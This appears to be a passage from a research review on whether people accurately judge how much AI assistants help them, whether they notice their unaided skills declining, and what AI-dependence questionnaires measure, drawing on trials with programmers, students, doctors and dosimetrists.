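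Later evidence also shows AI helping. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which people using Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. Nobody in the comparison worked without AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. A programmer who says today that AI speeds her up is probably right about the direction of the effect.

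It is less clear whether she is right about the amount, because the second trial did not produce a new comparison of developers' beliefs with measured results. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. The returning developers' 18% time saving would make them only 1.2 times as fast. But the two figures come from different people, the survey respondents had newer tools, and the trial lacked the most promising tasks, so the difference doesn't show how wrong anyone's estimate was. When METR published the survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study that had collected both beliefs and field measurements from the same people, its own 2025 trial.

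The survey gives some reasons to suspect that respondents exaggerated. Seven of them said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the public work of two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated the change. Two questions that METR designed to get roughly equivalent answers also produced noticeably different ones.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have led them to correct their estimates, or to overcorrect them. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, though it also considers that its staff may do a different kind of work. If knowing about the trial did lower their answers, people's reports of how much AI helps them depend partly on what they have read about how much it helps others.

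In the second trial, many developers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even when paid $50 an hour, and between 30% and 50% said they had chosen not to submit some tasks for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

They may have been right about those tasks, but because they kept them out of the trial, nobody could check, including them. Their reluctance is also some evidence that they found it hard to stop using AI, which is one kind of dependence. However, METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which probably put some people off.

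### Thirteen right answers and an estimate of seventeen

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested whether people know how well they reason with AI. Participants worked through 20 logic problems from the American Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT, and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. Afterwards they estimated how many they had got right.

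In the first study, all 246 participants used ChatGPT. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI for earlier research and averaged 9.45 correct answers. The second study had 452 participants, including a group without AI, and the researchers offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | Correct answers (of 20) | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
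| First study, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

ChatGPT raised scores by about three and a half points, and its users overestimated their scores by almost four. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news report on the research, suggests that AI may disconnect how competent people feel from how well they do. But the unaided group in the second study overestimated its score by just as much. In the first study, the AI users did seem more biased than the earlier test-takers, but the second study did not clearly replicate this. "None the wiser" is therefore a fair title, since participants judged themselves about as badly with AI as without it.

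Participants judged the help itself more accurately. In the second study, people with ChatGPT gave estimates 3.5 points higher than people without it, and their actual scores were 3.6 points higher. No participant made that comparison, though, because each worked either with ChatGPT or without it. In the first study, the researchers asked participants how many problems they would have solved without AI. The average answer was 11.6, which implies they thought ChatGPT had helped by 4.9 points. Compared with the earlier test-takers, they actually gained about 3.5 points, so they overestimated the help by roughly 40%. Before the test they had expected 4.3 points of help, so using ChatGPT for 20 problems made their estimate slightly less accurate.

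This is still much more accurate than the developers' estimates, which got the direction wrong. But someone who always believes that AI helps will be right whenever it does. To find out whether people can tell, researchers would need to give them some tasks where AI helps a lot, some where it helps a little and some where it gets in the way, then check whether their estimates match the actual effect.

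People were also only slightly able to tell which of their answers were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. In the second study, those with ChatGPT averaged 86 for correct answers and 83 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues summarised this using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer of theirs than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, while guessing would give 50%. A user who rechecked the five answers she was least confident in would not have caught many more mistakes than if she had picked five at random.

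### Do people who know more about AI judge better?

In both studies, participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, calls this "a very striking effect" in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. However, the correlation was only about 0.2, so self-rated technical understanding was associated with about 4% of the variation in people's errors.

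The participants had also rated their own AI literacy, so the result may not apply to people who really understand AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) pooled three comparisons of how much people thought they knew about AI with how well they did on tests of it, covering 2,765 people in total. The correlation was about 0.06, and the data were consistent with no correlation. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they handled an AI assistant in a science task, or how well they did. People who rate their AI literacy highly may just tend to rate themselves highly in general, including on a logic test.

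This makes it risky to rely on expert users for better survey estimates. An engineer who is sure he understands the assistant's limits may be no better than the analyst at estimating how much it helps him.

### Why the help can seem bigger than it is

Researchers have suggested several reasons why people misjudge how much AI helps them. One is that when an answer is fluent, people feel they have understood it. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) draws on older research in which students were strongly overconfident about material that felt easy to process, and often preferred comfortable ways of studying to effective ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that would normally prompt people to check, especially if they are new to a subject. When the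 analyst wrote her own memos, a weak argument usually got her stuck halfway down the second page, but an AI draft reads smoothly to the end even when its argument is weak.

A second possibility is that people mistake less effort for less time. Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort, and screen recordings showed them spending a smaller share of their time writing code and a somewhat larger share doing nothing visible. Yu and colleagues' participants also found simple tasks easier with a chatbot but saved hardly any time. If people judge how long a task took partly by how hard they worked, they would make this mistake. Neither study tested whether they do, however, and Becker and colleagues list the trade of speed for ease among the factors whose role in the slowdown is unclear. That trade may also be sensible. A tired programmer may prefer two easy hours to an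 hour and a half of hard work, and then incorrectly report that AI saved her time.

Third, people may count the assistant's knowledge as their own. This idea comes from research on internet search. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and colleagues had some people look up explanations online, such as how a zip works. Afterwards, these people rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects higher than people who had not searched rated theirs. In 2021, Adrian Ward reported that people who had answered general knowledge questions with Google's help became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without Google. He suggested that search is so quick and smooth that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends.

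An assistant that writes the whole answer could make it even harder for people to separate its contribution from their own, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support that they won't have in the test. But the first logic study offers some evidence against the idea. Before the test, participants estimated on average that they would solve 11.64 of the 20 problems without AI. After working through them all with ChatGPT, they estimated that they would have solved 11.61 without it. If they had been taking credit for ChatGPT's reasoning, the second number should have been higher. They seem to have overrated ChatGPT instead, since they guessed that it would get nearly 18 right on its own, when it averaged 13.65. However, the question named the AI, which may have reminded people of its contribution, and someone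 who has drafted memos with an assistant for a year doesn't get that reminder.

Finally, AI may create extra work for somebody other than the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. After firms adopted AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer at one of these firms could report her own faster coding accurately and still overestimate how much AI helps the firm. Similarly, the analyst knows that she spends four hours less on each memo, but she doesn't know whether the committee now spends longer working out what it means.

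### When more help means less skill

Someone who overestimates how much an assistant helps has less reason to look for its drawbacks. If the 16 developers had known in early 2025 that AI was slowing them down, they might have stopped using it for those tasks, or at least wondered what they gained from it.

However, an analyst who overestimates how much the assistant helps her also overestimates how much she depends on it, because both increase with how much it improves on what she could do alone. The developers who believed that AI saved them 20% of their time therefore thought they needed it more than they did. They would have finished those tasks faster without it, so they relied on it partly because they wrongly believed it sped them up. People are more likely to underestimate their dependence when they assume that they could still work alone as well as they used to.

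Suppose someone asks the analyst how many hours the assistant saves her on each memo. She remembers that a memo used to take six hours and now takes two, so she says four. But if she has lost so much practice that a memo would now take her 16 hours alone, the assistant saves her 14, and ten of those hours come from her own decline. If she says "it helps me more than it did last year," the assistant may have improved, she may have got worse at working without it, or both. In METR's survey, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Better models probably explain most of that rise, but the question could not have separated their effect from that of lost skill.

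The experiments could not have detected such a loss either. The logic test took participants under an hour. METR's first trial ran for months, but it compared tasks done with and without AI, not the developers' unaided work at the start and end of the trial. The analyst could make that comparison herself by writing a memo alone every few months. But the more she thinks the assistant helps her, the more she expects to lose by working without it on a Friday, and the less likely she is to try.

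## Do people notice when their unaided skill or judgment declines?

Several research teams have given students, programmers, doctors or paid volunteers an unaided test, which measures how well people perform without the assistant. Fewer teams have asked those people whether they thought their unaided performance had changed.

### What the assistant hides

As long as the analyst works with the assistant, nobody sees how well she would do alone. Suppose the investment committee would give a 7 out of 10 to the memos she wrote alone last January and an 8 to those she wrote with the assistant this January. She and the committee both see an improvement. But a memo she wrote alone today might earn only a 5, a two-point decline that the assistant's help hides.

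*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants' performance on logic puzzles with AI overstated how well they did later without it. In the final phase, when nobody had AI, those who had asked for help earlier solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker solvers from the start.

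A low score on an unaided test can have at least three causes, which people often lump together as deskilling:

| Cause | Example | How researchers can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| The person never learned the skill | A graduate who has always started memos from an AI draft | She never scored higher, even before she used AI |
| The person lost the skill | The analyst, if she can no longer build an argument from the figures | She used to score higher, and doesn't recover when she tries hard |
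| The person withholds effort | The analyst, if she could still write the memo but won't spend six hours on it | Her score recovers when she has a good reason to try |

Some of these three problems are probably easier to notice than others. Someone who gives up on a task usually knows it. The graduate has no better memos of her own to compare her current ones with, and someone who has slowly lost a skill has to remember how good she used to be to notice the loss.

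### Ten minutes of help with fractions

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other group worked alone. The researchers had given the AI the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

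The second experiment repeated this with a short test at the start, and the third used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions. The session took about 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, excluding those who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
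| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To stay in the analysis, people had to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, which was easy for anyone who could copy from the AI. As a result, the researchers dropped 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, and some of those who stayed in the AI group may have been unable to do fractions at all. The second experiment instead excluded people based on the opening test, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

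These people had not lost a skill, since nobody forgets how to subtract fractions in ten minutes. Some of them made less effort. In each experiment, the number of extra problems they skipped was about half the shortfall in problems solved, although the difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance. The group without AI had also just practised on 11 or 12 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while people who had copied answers missed most of that practice.

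In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. The 37 people who said they had ignored the AI solved 89%, more than the group that never had it. People who chose to ignore the AI may have been more determined, so these differences don't prove that copying answers caused the lower scores.

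Liu and colleagues did not measure whether participants noticed that they were doing worse, but they did check what participants said about their use of the AI. Of the 37 who reported no use, 31 had sent it no messages. People can evidently report what they did a few minutes ago, as Ericsson and Simon would expect. Noticing the decline would have been harder, because no participant saw how well she would have done if she had worked alone from the start.

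Liu and colleagues suggest that after people watch an AI finish problems in seconds, their own pace feels slow and the work feels more of a strain. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't learn what they can do. If they are right, a user might notice that a task feels hard but blame the task. The experiments did not test either explanation or show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

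An earlier trial in schools, published in 2025, had a similar result. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let high-school students practise mathematics with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to Liu and colleagues, the students did worse when they later worked unaided, but a version of the AI designed to guide them like a tutor partly prevented this. The trial helped establish that assistance during practice can harm later performance, but it is weaker evidence about adults who already have the skill, because the students were still learning.

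### Code that works and that nobody understands

Programmers who use AI to work with an unfamiliar tool can finish the job without learning the tool. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomised experiment at Anthropic, which makes Claude (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). In the experiment, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew, and then took a quiz on it (InfoQ, 2026). Those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand (Techzine, *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*). The AI users were not significantly faster on average.

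The engineers knew nothing about Trio to begin with, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. How they used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn.

Programming students show the same contrast between their marks and what they remember. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and 26 students without it scored 69%. When the researchers then asked them to recall any line of the code they had just submitted, 22 of the 26 students without AI could do so accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 with AI. Students could easily try this on themselves, and they would learn more from it than from their marks.

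Many programmers notice that they aren't learning. In a survey for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 93.1% of developers agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they then did not understand. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, most participants said that people learn less deeply with AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. One said that "sometimes it feels like, without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

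These interviews are evidence against the idea that people don't notice what AI does to their skills. A developer can remember staring at working code and failing to follow it, but she still may not know whether she would score 40% or 65% on a quiz. Some interviewees may also have been repeating the common belief that AI makes people learn less, which agrees with the experiments.

### Four weeks of checking the news

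Few studies have repeatedly tested people's unaided judgement and also asked them how well they thought they were doing. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) did both with 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants first decided alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that tried to talk them out of any mistakes, and finally judged new items alone.

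Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after discussing an item than before. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last. They became worse at spotting fake news, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

The decline was smaller at the start of sessions, before participants had talked to the chatbot that day. It was 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People therefore seem to have recovered at least partly between sessions, which fits tiredness or reduced effort better than a lost skill. The study also had no comparison group that judged the news for four weeks without AI, and such a group might have grown bored and careless too.

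Participants could hardly have detected the decline from their own results. A fall of 15.3 points means about one extra mistake in every six or seven judgements, and each person's accuracy at the end of a session was measured on only four new items. In each session, the researchers also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to tell true from false and what they had been thinking during the conversations. They then sorted all 67 people by how their answers had changed.

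Eighteen participants (27%) began as sceptics and ended up believing that the AI had taught them something. Rani and colleagues present them as people who felt they were improving while they got worse. But the cited decline is an average over all the participants, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse.

Another 14 people (21%), whom the researchers call "Dependency Developers", at first described their own efforts and later described accepting the AI's guidance. In the last session, one said that the chatbot had checked the stories and added, "I was fairly passive in this process." That person had noticed a change in how hard they worked during the conversation, but did not say that they had become worse at spotting fakes.

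The figure of 14 is also uncertain. The researchers quote the same person's remark about being passive as an example of the eight "Growing Skeptics", who supposedly kept their distance from the AI. Because they treat one remark as a sign of both dependence and independence, another team might well have sorted the participants differently.

### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the doctors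 still did some examinations without it.

In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned the skill.

The researchers worked from medical records and did not report what the doctors believed about their own performance. A doctor would have had trouble noticing the drop, partly because doctors don't see the adenomas they miss. The numbers were also small. In the second period, each doctor did an average of 34 examinations without AI. A doctor would have found adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate, and chance alone would typically shift the count by two or three.

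It is far from certain that AI caused the drop, because this was an observational study and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

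Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worries most that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced were different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and some other differences, but could not adjust for all of them. Zhou also points out that they had no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Those times could have helped researchers distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, since a doctor who looks for four minutes instead of eight may be as skilled as before.

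The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. During the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with AI and 22.4% of those they examined without it. Both figures are below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI, so something other than lost skill, such as a change in the patients or the workload, may have lowered both. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

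Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but were neither better nor worse afterwards than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these seven did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period, so the study could have missed a modest change.

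Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect might therefore wear off once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, describes a Japanese hospital that had AI in only half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not fall. The doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss. Still, the three studies together make it doubtful that AI generally makes doctors worse at this task.

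### "My intuition is rusting"

Some people do come to believe that their skills are fading. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that treats cancer with radiation. The hospitals had introduced an AI system, which the researchers call RadPlan, that proposes where the radiation should go and how much to use. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched staff think aloud as they worked.

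With the system, staff planned treatments 15% faster, made slightly better plans, and reported more confidence, so a survey about confidence would have shown no sign of a problem. But within a few months, some of the more reflective clinicians felt uneasy. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often had an immediate sense that something in a plan was off. The researchers adopted the phrase "intuition rust" for the dulling of expert judgement.

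Around the sixth month, the complaints became more concrete. By the ninth, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who design the treatment plans, said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, and it took them longer than it used to. This exercise was informal, so the evidence for intuition rust is mainly what the staff said and what the researchers saw them do.

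People sometimes saw changes in their own skill or habits more clearly when someone else raised the subject. One dosimetrist used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. When an interviewer raised this, she said, "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering." In another discussion, a doctor asked what would happen if the AI failed after everyone had forgotten how to think. Others then described near-misses that they had not previously connected with a loss of skill.

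The researchers also added a feature to RadPlan that showed staff what colleagues had decided in similar cases and why. Some participants said that seeing others overrule the AI reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a sign of slipping vigilance. This fits research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias more readily in others than in oneself.

For a year, researchers visited these clinicians, asked how their skills were changing and invited them to draw cartoons about it. Most users don't have such help in noticing a decline. The questions may also have encouraged the clinicians to see a decline that was small or absent. Many of the staff feared for their profession, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier work. It is hard to say how much their skills declined without a measurement of how well they planned by hand before RadPlan arrived.

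A few participants found ways to check themselves without relying on how they felt. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another had colleagues guess what the AI would propose before they ran it, with a free coffee for the closest guess. A third reviewed a case with the AI off after three instant approvals in a row.

These studies don't show whether people notice when their unaided skill or judgment declines. Liu and colleagues and Budzyń and colleagues measured performance but not whether people noticed a decline. Ehsan and colleagues recorded what people noticed, but barely measured how well they performed. Fernandes and colleagues came close by asking people how many logic problems they would have solved without ChatGPT, but never tested them without it. Researchers could measure both by having people predict their score just before each unaided test.

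### When the service goes down

An outage is an unplanned test of unaided skill. One of the dosimetrists feared what would happen if RadPlan was unavailable for a week, and a real outage could show whether she was right. Some of METR's programmers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, which users can't do during an outage.

Suppose the assistant fails on a Friday at the pension fund. The analysts who normally lean on it heavily take eight hours over a memo instead of two, while those who hardly use it take six instead of five. Something else must have slowed everybody down, perhaps a difficult week in the markets, so a researcher would subtract the light users' delay from the heavy users':

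delay due to losing the assistant = (8 − 2) − (6 − 5) = 5 hours

The calculation assumes that a difficult week would have delayed both groups equally. It also measures dependence rather than lost skill. To look for lost skill, the researcher would have to compare unaided work from this outage with work from an earlier one, or with memos from before the assistant was available.

Short outages are less useful for measuring unaided skill, since people can wait them out, do something else or switch to a rival assistant. An analyst who goes to lunch until the service returns will produce a memo as good as usual, but later. Her waiting is some evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show how well she would have written the memo without the assistant.

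Users might also draw the wrong lesson from an outage. After struggling through a Friday without the assistant, the analyst would know that she works much faster with it. But she would naturally compare that Friday with the previous one, when she had help, rather than with the Fridays of last January, when she wrote alone. She could therefore discover that she depends on the assistant without realising that her unaided skill has declined.

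### Skills that people no longer need

Losing a skill may be harmless if a person never needs it again. People who work with AI all day may reasonably prefer to practise something else. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, concludes that people with AI are often more capable than people alone. It finds only thin field evidence that people who use AI become less capable without it, and notes that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests the opposite.

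The computer scientist Allan Tucker, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, put one side of the argument about colonoscopy as "who cares if more cancer is identified". If doctors with AI find more adenomas than doctors ever found alone, patients are better off even if the doctors have become worse without it. At the Polish centres, however, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 24% afterwards, counting examinations both with and without it. The patients and the workload had changed too, so the figures don't show whether the benefit of AI outweighed the loss of skill.

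Some skills are also worth keeping because others depend on them. Liu and colleagues accept that people could leave fractions to a calculator, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. Other skills are needed to check the AI's work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who had used AI did particularly badly on debugging, the skill they would need to find its mistakes. The analyst might be happy never to write another first draft, but if writing drafts is how she learned to recognise a weak argument, she may lose that ability too.

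Even someone who would gladly give up a skill needs to know that it is declining. A doctor who knows that she misses more adenomas without AI can search longer when it is off or ask to have it switched on, but she has no reason to do either if she thinks she is as good as ever.

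## What do questionnaires about AI dependence pick up?

Researchers usually study dependence on AI by asking people about it, and rarely by taking the AI away. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, almost all of which relied on surveys. In a typical survey, people rate how strongly they agree with a handful of statements, such as that they feel uneasy without AI, and the researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score. Someone who works much worse without an assistant will score high only if the statements describe her.

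### Questions from addiction research

Most of the scales come from research on addiction. In 2024, Sen-Chi Yu and two colleagues published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which they tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. They adapted it from the criteria for internet gaming disorder, which the American Psychiatric Association lists as a condition that needs more research. People rate 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), so totals run from 11 to 44.

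| Sign of addiction | Statements, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Thoughts about ChatGPT stay in my mind |
| Needing more | I spend more and more time with it |
| Withdrawal | I get anxious and irritable when I can't use it |
| Loss of control | I open it without meaning to; I have tried to cut down and failed |
| Lost interests | I no longer care about things I used to enjoy |
| Harm | I put off tasks; I lose sleep; I carry on despite problems |
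| Concealment | I hide how much I use it |
| Escape | I turn to it when I feel helpless or anxious |

The pension-fund analyst would probably agree that she spends more and more time with her assistant, which gives her 3 points. If she strongly disagrees with the other ten statements, her total is 13. Suh and colleagues report the same median for the scale's original sample. Her score would be the same whether a memo now takes her three hours or two days to write alone, because none of the statements is about what she can do without the assistant.

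A contented user is especially unlikely to agree with the statements on withdrawal and on failing to cut down. The analyst can't remember getting anxious without the assistant if it has always been there when she wanted it. The committee likes her memos, so she has never tried to cut down and has no failed attempts to report.

People depend on glasses in much the same way. Someone who can't drive without them doesn't lie awake thinking about them, hide them from her family or try to give them up. Until her glasses broke, she would score very low on a scale of problematic glasses use.

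This is a fault only if researchers use the scale for the wrong purpose. According to *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026), Yu's team designed the scale to identify unhealthy or maladaptive use. A score of 13 is therefore decent evidence that ChatGPT isn't seriously harming the analyst's life, but hardly any evidence that she could manage without it.

Other scales have similar origins. Shunsen Huang and colleagues adapted five questions from a smartphone addiction scale, covering over-reliance, excessive use, harm, withdrawal and loss of control. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh, Hartanto and Majeed published in 2025, combines a framework for behavioural dependence with self-determination theory, the idea that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. One study in Dagnino and colleagues' review took seven questions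 from a scale of fast-food addiction.

The Dependence on Artificial Intelligence Scale measures something different, with five components that include feeling vulnerable, wanting other people's approval and being afraid of becoming obsolete. A nervous job-seeker who barely uses AI could plausibly score higher on it than the analyst.

A few questionnaires come closer to measuring practical dependence. The 12-item LLM-D12 scores reliance on AI for tasks separately from reliance on it for company (Tran, 2026, *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*). Its task questions cover memory, decisions and the automation of work (*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, 2026). An eight-item scale in *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* includes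 reduced independent thinking. The analyst would probably score higher on these scales, but so would a manager who gives the assistant all his routine work and could still do it himself.

A study's questions can also measure something other than what its title suggests. Dagnino and colleagues compared titles with questions in seven studies that treated problematic use as handing too much of one's thinking to AI. They judged that only two studies used questions that matched, three used questions about addictive behaviour, and the other two used a mixture or something unclear.

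### Dependent by their own account

People who call themselves dependent on AI can still score low on dependence scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Ashlee Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 people in the United States, aged 18 to 25, who used AI chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four of them agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots, yet their overall scores on existing dependence scales were on the "disagree" side.

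The table gives the median answer to some of the statements, where 1 always means strong disagreement.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Highest possible answer | The 74 who felt dependent | The other 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I become fully absorbed when using it | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| I always need it to be available | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I rely on it too much | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy or upset when I can't use it | 4 | 2 | 1 |
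| I find it hard to control my use | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| I have tried to cut down and failed | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The scales clearly pick up something, since the 74 people who called themselves dependent gave higher answers than the others to the first four statements. But at least half of the 74 strongly disagreed that they had tried to cut down and failed. They also tended to disagree that they relied on AI "too much", which people who call themselves dependent could do if they think they rely on it the right amount.

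Failed attempts to stop may be more common elsewhere. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, describes a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 65.8% reported such attempts. The surveys differed in too many ways to show why the rate was higher.

The 74 differed more visibly from the rest in how often they used AI. They typically used it several times a day and said their use had "increased a lot", while the others typically used it several times a week and said it had "increased a little". Sessions were typically the same length in both groups. The analyst has one long session every Friday, so she would not stand out on frequency either.

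The scales may be right, and the 74 people, who applied their own definitions of dependence, may be wrong about themselves. Milton and colleagues didn't test what anyone could do without a chatbot, so the mismatch doesn't show who is right. But researchers looking only for addiction would have missed most of these people.

Some respondents described gradual change in detail. One programmer now had AI write large parts of code that the programmer used to write alone, and blamed fading skills on spending "less time coding and more time reviewing code". Nearly the same thing happened to the analyst, who didn't notice it. Nobody measured the programmer's skills, but a person could accurately report the change from writing to reviewing without a test.

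### What bystanders noticed

Milton and colleagues also asked participants whether they knew anyone who was dependent on AI chatbots. The researchers call those who did "bystanders". One bystander knew somebody who paused in every conversation to look things up with AI. Another knew a parent who had asked a chatbot when the children should get up and go to bed. Others described people who couldn't reply to someone until they had asked AI what to say, or who neglected their relationships.

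Users and bystanders mostly raised the same themes, but they sometimes saw the same habit differently. One user felt that feedback from chatbots had made them more sociable and better at communicating. One bystander hated it when people used AI to talk to them, and said that anyone who wanted to talk to a robot could do so directly. Both may be right, since AI can make a message easier to write but less pleasant to receive.

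The bystanders were describing people they knew, not the 74, so nobody can check whether the people they described would have agreed. They also saw only part of what those people did. Researchers could learn more by asking each user to name a friend or colleague and giving both the same questions about the user. If the friend reported a change that the user didn't, testing the user without AI could show who was right.

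### A rise over fourteen months

The best evidence that self-reports can detect a gradual rise in dependence comes from Suh and colleagues, who followed 114 adults. The participants answered Huang's five questions in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025, so they never had to remember how dependent they used to be.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues ran the five-week experiment that supplied the first two rounds (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025). They asked 89 people to talk to an assistant for at least ten minutes a day about topics such as stress and personal struggles, while another 60 carried on as usual. Dependence scores rose by about 9% in the first group and 10% in the second, but neither rise was statistically significant. At the end, 13 of the 89 and 9 of the 60, about 15% of each group, had at least one of the five symptoms.

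Two individual symptoms did rise significantly. The daily users reported more distress when they couldn't use AI, and the comparison group reported more trouble cutting down. But with five symptoms measured in each of two groups, one of these results could well be due to chance.

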